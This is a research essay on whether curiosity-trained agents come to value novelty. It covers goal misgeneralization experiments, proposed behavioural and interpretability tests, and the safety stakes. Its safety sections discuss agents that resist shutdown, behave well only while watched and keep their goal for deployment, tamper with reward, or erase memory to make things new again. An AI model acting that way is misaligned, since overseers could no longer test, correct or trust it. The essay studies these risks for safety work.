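If new rooms in training always had blue doors, the agent's behavior there cannot show whether it was looking for novelty or for blue doors, so a test has to separate the two. Researchers have done this for ordinary task rewards in experiments on goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designer rewarded.

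### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations with deep neural networks. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

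An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

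The same problem arises for curiosity in Super Mario Bros., where new scenery lies mostly to the right. An agent that has learned to run right and jump will find plenty of it. Pathak and colleagues ran their curiosity-trained policy on new levels without adapting it, and it did well on the third level, which has different structures and enemies from the first. The agent's skill carried over, but it may have been running right out of habit rather than looking for new scenery.

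Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin, with no discernible difference between the two cases. The policy and the value estimate therefore tracked different things, and neither tracked the coin. A curious agent's estimate of future bonuses could be just as poor a guide to what its policy pursues.

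Moving right through a wall looks more like a routine than a goal. To tell goals from routines, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. If both are equally likely beforehand,

P(goal | path) = p_goal / (p_goal + p_fixed)

where p_goal is the probability of the path averaged over agents with different goals, and p_fixed is its probability averaged over arbitrary fixed policies. They tried this on sample paths in a small grid, with every open square as a possible goal. A path to the place where the goal used to be came out as more than 99.9 per cent likely to be goal-directed. A path from a policy that had memorised one route, and then started somewhere else, came out at about 7 per cent.

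The same calculation could include "reach an unvisited square" as a possible goal. But the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

Another of their experiments bears on whether exploration can become an end in itself. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Exploration helps an agent earn the task reward, roughly as keys help it open chests, and a curiosity bonus also rewards exploration directly.

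### How often training has to separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

Other games need more varied training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of grid maze. In two of them, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels required different behaviour for the right goal than for the wrong one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

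They also prove why training can fail to rule out the wrong goal when only a small share of levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the two goals differ in only 1 per cent of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting it. Likewise, if newness and blue doors coincide in 99 rooms out of 100, an agent that follows blue doors loses very little of its bonus.

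One remedy is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, because the goals tend to lead to different behaviour on those levels. In a maze where cheese usually lay in the corner, this worked even when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. It worked less well when the program's estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

The goal an agent appears to have can also change during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an open grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Training typically went through three long stages, with quick changes between them:

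1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Anyone who tested the mouse in the middle stage would conclude that it wanted the corner. Elliott and colleagues estimated the complexity of the policy at each stage, which is roughly how precisely the weights have to be set to produce it. The averages over 25 networks were 28, 126 and 329. Their theory describes an idealised learner that prefers a simple policy to a better but more complex one until it has seen n* episodes, where

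n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average return)

If two policies have complexities of 28 and 126, and the more complex one earns 0.1 more per episode, it would replace the simpler one after about 8,900 episodes. If it earns only 0.01 more, the switch would take about 114,000 episodes.

In the four-arm maze, a fixed sequence earns the same return as tracking novelty, so if the sequence is simpler, this learner would keep it however long it trained. How closely ordinary training follows the theory is still unknown, but the result is a reason to expect habits wherever they earn the full bonus.

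### Four tests for a curious agent

These tests are for an agent with frozen weights and a memory.

One test is to show the agent part of the maze first. In the four-arm maze, the tester opens one door at random, lets the agent visit that arm, and then does the same with a second door, also chosen at random. Then all four doors open. An agent that tracks novelty always goes to one of the two remaining arms. An agent that picks at random does so half the time. An agent that follows the sequence north, east, south, west goes to the arm after the one it just left, which is new two times out of three. It would choose a new arm in all of ten tests less than 2 per cent of the time.

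An agent with the rule "take the unvisited door" would also pass. To detect such an agent, the tester can put the only new room behind a wall that opens with a lever that did nothing in training, then let the agent see the lever work once. An agent that only has a rule about doors should then leave the lever alone.

The agent might also leave the lever alone because it hasn't understood how the lever works. The tester can check this by putting a task reward behind the same wall. If the agent pulls the lever for the reward but not for a new room, it knows how to use the lever but doesn't have novelty as a goal.

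A third test measures how much task reward the agent will give up for something new. The tester offers it a choice between a new room and a known reward of size m, and varies m. If the agent chooses the new room with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−k(v − m))

then v is the reward at which it is indifferent, and k is how sharply it responds to the difference. Suppose v is 0.6 for a new room and 0.2 for a familiar room that looks the same. The agent then gives up 0.4 for newness itself. With a habit triggered by the look of the room, both figures would be equal, however large they were.

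Even consistent trade-offs don't prove that an agent has an internal value. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of research on language models, distinguishes a scale that only summarises an agent's choices from one that produces them. A rule that makes the agent take unvisited doors 80 per cent of the time could also make it trade other things for novelty, even if it doesn't value novelty.

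Finally, the tester can make information useless. For example, the agent has already found the task reward, the next episode will use a different maze, and there is just enough time left to look into one new room. A small reward for staying put makes the result clearer, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by looking. An instrumental explorer should stay put, but only if it knows the episode is about to end. It should explore when the room could still be useful, so the tester needs to run both versions.

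### The noisy television

The noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching static, offers another test. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the agent's next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g is the part that depends on what the agent does and where it is, and ε is pure noise. More experience reduces the agent's uncertainty about g but not about ε. A bonus for prediction error rewards both.

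In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, which it had to cross to earn a single reward. The agent never found the reward without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach the reward every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the reward consistently after long training.

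Random events can keep producing a bonus even when the predictor is perfect. If the bonus is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened, an agent changing channels on a television with 16 equally likely channels earns about 2.8 per press forever, but almost nothing in a familiar room. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that a remote control also defeats the method of Pathak and colleagues, which ignores whatever the agent can't affect.

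In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent trained with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that used a goal-directed method. It continued to do so after it had found the goal.

Like Schmidhuber, Hou and colleagues reward learning progress. A second network estimates the predictor's log error before its latest update, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current log error. If the error for a new room falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69, while static gets no bonus. In a 3D maze, agents trained this way explored more than agents trained with the other bonuses the researchers tried.

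In these experiments, the television was present while the agents learned from their curiosity bonus. An agent that stayed in front of it may only have learned that watching it led to reward. A better test of what the agent values would introduce the television after training, with the weights frozen.

The tester could use two televisions, one that repeats the same ten pictures and one that never repeats a picture. An agent drawn to flickering light should watch both. An agent that values things it has never seen should lose interest in the repeating one but might watch the other indefinitely. An agent that values learning should leave both. So an agent that keeps watching static, which never repeats, may still value novelty, but in a sense its designer didn't intend.

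### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the tests to the six things that training could produce. The correlate goal in this example is a liking for bright objects.

| What training left behind | Two arms already visited | New room behind a lever | Task reward given up for a new room | Two televisions | Information made useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental exploration | Tries new arms until it finds the reward | Pulls if the room might help | What it expects to earn back | Leaves both once they prove useless | Stops exploring |
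| Exploratory habit | Follows its routine | Ignores the lever | The same as for a familiar room | Treats both alike | Continues |
| Novelty-sensitive rule about doors | Goes to a new arm | Ignores the lever | More than for a familiar room, if a door leads there | Ignores both | Continues |
| Correlate goal | Goes to the brightest arm | Pulls if it expects something bright | Depends on brightness | Watches both | Continues if something bright is there |
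| Valuing novelty | Goes to a new arm | Pulls | More than for a familiar room | Leaves the repeating one first | Continues |
| Reward-seeking | Goes where it expects a bonus | Pulls if it expects a bonus | Up to the bonus it expects | Watches whichever it expects to pay | Continues if it expects a bonus |

No single test can show that an agent values novelty, but a combined test comes close. The tester puts a dull, dark room behind the lever, lets the agent find the task reward first, and leaves just enough time to pull the lever and look inside. An agent driven by a habit, a rule about doors, a liking for bright objects or instrumental exploration would have no reason to pull the lever.

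If the agent pulls the lever anyway, it may value novelty or expect a bonus. Wiping the table of visits could separate these, provided the agent knows about the table. The agent may also want something that correlates with novelty, such as getting far from the start. Building the new room right beside the start would rule out that explanation, but the tester can't rule out every other correlate, including ones nobody has thought of.

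### Opposite beliefs for language models

With a language model, a tester can change what the model believes about where new things are. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about a grader in a similar way, by training matched copies of a model on invented documents. To test for novelty, the documents could describe an office computer system with two folders. One copy learns that the archive holds files it has never seen and that the inbox holds duplicates of files it has already read. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, in which they may open one folder.

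Suppose the copy that believes the archive is new opens it 80 per cent of the time, and the other copy opens it 30 per cent of the time. The gap in log-odds is

log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.2

A fixed habit of opening archives would give a gap of zero. But the model may open new files because it thinks they will help, or because it thinks the grader likes exploration. To rule out the first explanation, the tester could put the complete answer to each task in the prompt, which would make the files useless. To test the second, the tester could make four copies of the model, combining each belief about the folders with a belief about which folder the grader wants opened. Where the two beliefs conflict, a model that values novelty should open the folder it believes is new, and a reward-seeker should open the one it believes the grader prefers.

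The tester would also have to run the whole procedure on the model from before curiosity training. If the gap was already 2.0 then, the bonus added little. A gap of zero would be informative only if the copies could correctly report which folder was new.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Researchers can also look for a goal in the network's internal activity. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Which goal it pursued depended partly on the maze's layout. Predictions based on three measures of distance were right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

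About halfway through the network, its activity at each step consists of 128 grids of numbers, 11 of which tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 grids with the values from another maze. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

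Mini and colleagues then raised one number, out of 32,768, at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. The researchers concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found.

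In a similar experiment on a curiosity-trained agent, researchers might find a grid that marks unvisited rooms. If they edited it so that a familiar room registered as new, and the agent then went there, this would show that the policy represents newness and uses it to choose. That would rule out a fixed sequence of moves, but not the rule "take the unvisited door", which could use the same signal. To test for that rule, the researchers would need to repeat the edit with the room behind the lever and see whether the agent pulled it. If no edit worked, that would show little, because the network might represent newness elsewhere.

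In language models, reward may act on something that was already there before the reward training. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models to move through mazes described in text. One kind of emoji tile earned a reward and another a penalty, and neither emoji had an obvious emotional meaning. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over paths that ended on a rewarded tile and subtracted the average over other paths. This gave a direction in the model's activity that was nearly opposite to the corresponding direction for penalised tiles.

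When Han and colleagues pushed a model's activity in the penalty direction, it doubted its answers, kept interrupting its own reasoning and refused more requests. Pushing in the reward direction had the opposite effects. Models that had never trained on the maze responded the same way, so they conclude that training used an existing direction. They interpret this direction as the model's estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals.

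Williams points out that they took these measurements where a path ended and found no separate value for each option the model could choose. The direction may therefore register how well a path has gone without helping the model decide which one to take. Williams sees stronger evidence in Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers one task to another. Pushing along it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise turn down. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and pushing had no effect in a larger model.

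A language model probably has an internal direction for "this is new" before any curiosity training. Finding that direction after training would show that the model can recognise novelty, and finding that it had become stronger would show that training affected it, but neither would show that the model wants novelty. The direction might also be active when the model writes about a curious character. Williams raises this problem for emotions, because Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same internal directions for the user's emotions and the assistant's.

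More convincing evidence would be that the model computes a separate novelty score for each available action before it chooses. Changing a score should change the choice, even when the information is useless and doesn't affect the grade. This would show that expected novelty drives the model's choices, though not that the model feels curious.

### Which tests researchers have run

Several studies have tested curiosity-trained agents in new environments without further training. Pathak and colleagues used new Mario levels, and Parisi and colleagues used grid worlds. Burda and colleagues also moved curious agents to new Mario levels, but kept training them with the bonus, so their results show how well learning transfers, not what an agent seeks once its weights are frozen.

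Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiment with false visit counts comes closest to showing an agent some arms beforehand, but it changed the information the agents had about their past, not what they had experienced. Researchers have used the noisy television many times, mostly to compare bonuses during training.

None of the curiosity studies discussed so far put the only new room behind an action that had never led to novelty, measured how much task reward a frozen agent would give up for a new room, or made information useless. Researchers may have run similar tests in work with other aims. The belief experiments concerned graders. Mini and colleagues examined networks trained for cheese, and Han and colleagues examined networks trained for emoji tiles, both without a curiosity bonus.

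## What each outcome would mean for safety

A developer may have to decide whether to deploy a curiosity-trained agent before anyone has tested what it values. The harm it could do depends partly on whether training led it to value novelty or gave it exploratory habits.

### When a means becomes an end

Designers pay for exploration because it helps with a task. An agent that values novelty treats this means as an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy show how badly such a mix-up can turn out, using an example with three states:

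| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave, which works with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

The best policy is to keep moving. If ε is 1/100 and M is 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

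Now suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the instrumental goal, because the agent has to pass through there. A full round then appears to give a total reward of 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there permanently. By the true measure, it scores −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

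Marklund and colleagues define the mix-up, apart from shifts and changes of scale, as

r̂ = (1 − κ) · r + κ · V

where r is the true reward, V is the value of a state (how much reward the agent can expect to follow from it), r̂ is the reward the agent trains on, and κ is the degree of mixing. With the numbers above, a κ of about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

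The proof covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble whenever an agent can't often reach the most rewarding states but can often return to states that help it get there and offer little reward themselves. They cite an agent trained on a learned reward function in Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded it for being close to success.

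A place stops being new once an agent has visited it, so how long a taste for novelty delays the agent depends on how much there is to explore. Suppose an agent that repairs software values each repair at 20 and each new file it reads at 1. Reading a file takes one step, and after each repair the agent waits about 100 steps for its next job with no files to read. If the job gives it access to 500 files, a patient agent reads all of them before making the repair, which is then 500 steps late. If the job gives it access to the whole internet, it may never make the repair. Curiosity that causes a small delay in a maze could therefore stop an agent from finishing anything in a larger world.

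An agent that values novelty would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would find nothing new afterwards. The same is true of most goals that an agent can pursue only while running. Marklund and colleagues describe an odder case, in which a person wants the agent to shut down and the agent gets reward for steps towards shutting down. The agent then has an incentive to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

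A developer can reward exploration as an end without adding a curiosity bonus. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices, and people often choose something for what it will lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may infer that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of reward learning can treat the whole value of a state as its reward. Their proof assumes unlimited data on choices between single steps by people who take future rewards into account. Through the same error, people who approve of an agent's searching because it usually leads to an answer could teach it that searching is good in itself.

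These results describe policies that maximise the reward function they are given. A curiosity-trained policy might not do that, and a novelty bonus is rarely an exact mixture of reward and value. The results apply most directly to an agent that actually weighs novelty against its task.

### Exploring enough to be sure

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They consider agents that are certain to do as well as possible in the long run, whatever computable environment they are in:

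V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V^π(h) is its expected future reward under its policy π, and V*(h) is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from that point.

If such an agent has pressed a red button ten times and gained nothing, its observations still fit an environment in which the eleventh press brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must eventually press the button again. The same reasoning applies after every later press. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

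If one of these actions has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance that the agent survives n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.01, that is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500. In the long run, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. For a capable agent in the real world, becoming unable to destroy itself would be a serious loss of capacity. The proof also assumes that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever.

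The theorem holds for any event, so it applies to the collapse of a dam as well as to the agent's destruction. If the agent keeps having opportunities to cause the collapse, it eventually will.

Unlike the agents in the theorem, a trained network does not have to do well in every computable environment, and a deployed agent does not run forever. The theorem's agents also explore for the sake of reward, since they can never rule out that an action will bring it. An agent that valued novelty would have less reason to repeat an action once it knew the result, but more reason to try all the others. Trying 500 different actions with a 1 per cent risk each is as dangerous as trying one such action 500 times. The theorem is best read as a warning about how much an agent explores, whatever its motive.

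### Agents that want only knowledge

Laurent Orseau designed agents whose only goal is to learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents the first of them as fully autonomous, because it needs no teacher to define tasks and hand out rewards. Most reinforcement learning agents have to balance exploring against using what they know. Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that this trade-off disappears for a knowledge-seeker, because exploring is already its goal (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

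Orseau also argues that a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to cheat. An agent that wants reward could take over the device that delivers it, but a knowledge-seeking agent can't learn anything by feeding itself information it already knows. He suggests that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he is not completely sure.

With Mark Ring, he tested the idea on an imaginary "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses. They argue that a reward-seeker would use the box, but a knowledge-seeker would not use it consistently. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a knowledge-seeker might prefer the real world if the box can't produce truly random observations and the agent can't already predict its environment.

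The definition of knowledge also matters. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares an agent that seeks entropy, or unpredictability, with one that seeks information about which environment it is in. If the entropy-seeker tosses a coin it knows to be fair, it counts each toss as one bit, so it can go on tossing forever, much as a curious agent can keep watching television static. The information-seeker gains nothing from the same coin, because the result doesn't change its beliefs about the world. It would gain one bit from opening a sealed box if it had two equally likely hypotheses about the box and opening it would show which was true.

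According to *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, the information-seeker also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This does not contradict the result of Cohen and colleagues, because their agents must eventually collect as much reward as possible in every environment and the information-seeker does not have to. It can leave a suspicious button alone to protect its chances of learning other things.

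This kind of safety is limited because the agent avoids only the loss of its own future knowledge. Once it had read every book in a library, burning the library down would not be a trap in this sense.

A network trained with a curiosity bonus also lacks the complete record of its past that Orseau's ideal agents keep. If it valued what was new to it and could erase its own memory, it might cheat by making familiar things new again. Whether it would want to depends on whether it would judge the plan by what it knows now or by what it would know afterwards.

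### The hope that a curious AI would protect people

Some people expect curiosity to make an AI safer. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI was probably the safest kind. He argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023).

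The argument needs several premises:

1. Training can make an AI curious in the intended sense.
2. The AI finds people more interesting than anything it could make from the same resources.
3. People stay interesting.
4. The best way to study people leaves them alive, free and well.

An AI that wants information has some reason to protect what it hasn't yet studied, since it could never recover what it destroyed. It is less clear how long this protection would last. Jürgen Schmidhuber shares part of Musk's optimism, but in his own theory of curiosity the reward comes from learning progress, which ends once there is nothing left to learn. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by people as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. After that, he expects them to be more interested in each other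 and to move into space, where there is far more sunlight. He also says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they will lose interest in life once they understand it.

Schmidhuber thinks people would survive this loss of interest because AIs would have no desire to wipe them out, just as people are smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them. But he admits that people have accidentally exterminated many species, so his hope depends more on AIs leaving for somewhere better than on their curiosity.

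Scott Alexander's reply to Musk, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), begins by observing that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and let the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations instead. Or it might study people for a thousand years and then decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting. These scenarios can't be checked as forecasts, but each is compatible with intense curiosity about people, so an AI's curiosity is not enough to keep people safe.

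Alexander also doubts that training could produce the intended curiosity. Suppose an AI explores lost cities in the jungle and sends probes to distant moons, and so passes every test. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case an empty solar system would satisfy it. Or it might be curious about everything that exists but not about what could exist, and so prevent people from having children because they would complicate its picture. Both goals are correlates of the curiosity Musk has in mind and produce the same behaviour in training.

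*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* points out that most people are more curious about what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than about how many valence electrons carbon has, though the second fact is far more important. If human curiosity depends this much on human values, specifying it may be as hard as specifying those values.

Musk defended a revised version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with this goal would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe, but they don't help chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees. Patel then asked why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into.

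Musk answered that removing humanity would free enough resources for only slightly more robots, while the AI would lose all the information that people provide. This is a reasonable point about the tradeoff, but it applies best to an AI that would otherwise make identical robots, and Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds. Even if the AI kept some people, the argument sets no minimum for their number or their living conditions. Musk does not expect people to control something far more intelligent than they are, and he called his predictions about xAI's chatbot Grok "only probabilities".

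Patel also questioned the link between seeking truth and behaving well, since Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system will do their physics within it. This explains how good science can happen in a bad cause, but it is no reason to expect that an AI that is good at physics will care about people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add more recent evidence in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. They take this as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. The incident is weak evidence of what a curiosity bonus would do, because it followed an instruction and involved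 no such bonus, but it does show that an AI's behavior can be far from what its developer wants. They also argue that an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient way of producing truths.

A plan that relies on producing one exact kind of curiosity needs people who can check whether training produced it. In 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk had dismissed safety teams as powerless and said safety was everyone's job at the company (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*).

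### Habits that explore in the wrong place

An exploratory habit can do harm without any of this planning. Suppose a robot learns in a simulated building to try every switch it finds. In an empty office this wastes electricity, but in a hospital it could turn off a ventilator. If the robot's weights are frozen and it has only the habit, it won't learn from the accident and will try the next switch as well. If each press has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 presses is about 63 per cent.

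The same robot may also fail to explore where it should. If it has a habit of looking behind blue doors and the developer uses it to search for gas leaks, it will miss a leak behind a green door. Because the search looks thorough, people may assume the building is safe.

Habits are probably less dangerous than values. A habit runs only when its cue appears, and a simple obstacle such as a locked door usually stops it. An agent with only habits has no goal to protect, so it won't hide its behaviour from its developers or plan ways to avoid retraining.

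A habit with a narrow cue can still have wide effects. If a company runs a million copies of a software agent that opens any attachment it hasn't seen before, a single malicious file could reach every copy. A common cue can also set off exploration in worlds the agent has never visited, as it did with Parisi and colleagues' agents, which tend to open or pick up whatever is in front of them.

The claim that habits are easier to retrain is even less certain. In the side-door calculation, an agent that entered 90 per cent of the time needed about 660 penalised decisions to fall to 50 per cent. If an agent has 40 separate habits of this strength, reducing them all to 50 per cent takes about 26,400 penalised decisions, and the developer has to find all 40 first. An agent that enters rooms because they are new might need only 660, provided the change carries over from one door to the rest.

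Retraining may also suppress a habit without removing it. A change of setting might then bring the habit back, as two free portions of food brought back the pigeons' varied pecking.

None of the studies discussed so far compared how hard it is to retrain the two kinds of agent. It seems safest to expect any one habit to be easy to correct once someone has found it, but not to assume the same of a large collection of habits.

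### Correlate goals and instrumental exploration

An agent that values a correlate of novelty can plan as well as one that values novelty itself, so it can be just as persistent. It poses an extra difficulty because nobody knows which goal to look for. A liking for bright objects is harmless in a maze, but it could lead a household robot to a fire. Once researchers know the goal, correcting it may be easy in a simple agent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

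Instrumental exploration stops once the agent no longer expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up to get it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first and might start to give 1 at some unknown time, but the agent sees a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good.

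How safe an agent is when it explores to achieve a goal depends on that goal, because the agent considers only the downsides that affect it. For example, an agent that wants to diagnose patients correctly may read private records unrelated to the current case, and stop only when they no longer improve its diagnoses.

### Comparing the outcomes

The table compares the outcomes for an agent that is capable enough to plan, except where training has left only habits or rules:

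| What training left behind | Likely harm | Ease of detection | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing novelty | Neglected tasks and risky experiments, growing with the agent's abilities | Fairly easy, unless the agent hides it | One change may carry over widely, but a capable agent may resist it |
| Correlate goal | Depends on the goal, and could be as severe | Hard, because testers may not think of the right goal | Often easy in simple agents once someone knows the goal |
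| Exploratory habit | Repeated accidents and missed discoveries | Easy for common cues, hard for rare ones | Easy one at a time, slow for a large collection |
| Novelty-sensitive rule | Similar to a habit, but less repetitive | Fairly easy | Probably easy, since one rule covers many cases |
| Instrumental exploration | Depends on the further goal | Easy if testers can make the information useless | Usually requires changing the goal or the cost of exploring |
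| Reward-seeking | Tampering with whatever assigns the reward | Hard if the agent recognises tests | Hard, because correction also works through reward |

The more harmful outcome may be the easier one to detect. If a habit appears in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that values novelty shows it wherever something new is within reach, so a simple agent with this value may be easier to identify than one with a few rare habits.

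An agent that values novelty and understands its situation could stay on task during tests because it expects to find more novelty after deployment. Retraining would then change how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching, but might leave the value unchanged. I would therefore rank valuing novelty as a minor fault in a small maze agent, but as a more serious risk than exploratory habits in an agent that can make long plans and act on the internet.

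### What a developer could do under uncertainty

A developer who doesn't know what lasting effect a curiosity bonus will have can train two policies and deploy only the second. The first policy explores and receives the bonus. The second learns the task from the data that the first collects, using only the task reward.

This works only if the two policies are separate. If the second policy learns by imitating the explorer, it may copy the explorer's habits. If both policies share weights, as they do in *Never Give Up*, setting the bonus to zero changes an input but doesn't remove what the network learned from the bonus.

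Removing an exploratory part after training can also make the agent worse at its task. In the earlier example based on Parisi and colleagues' combined scores, the agent opened a box 88 per cent of the time when the task score was neutral. Even if the task requires open boxes, training may have done little to raise the task score, because the exploration score already led the agent to open most of them. Without the exploration score, the agent opens the box only half the time. If the task score instead favours leaving the box alone by 3, removing the exploration score reduces opening from 27 to 5 per cent. The developer therefore has to test the agent again in the form people will use.

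If the agent still has to explore after deployment, a mentor can choose the risky actions for it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor, such as a person, whenever it explores, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The developer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster, but the mentor need not be an expert at the task. The proof also assumes that the possibilities the agent considers from the start include the mentor's way of acting.

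Cohen and colleagues list other methods, including exploring in a simulator and taking only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. That probability has to be very high. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being reversible, an agent that takes 500 such steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. At 99.99 per cent per step, the chance is about 95 per cent.

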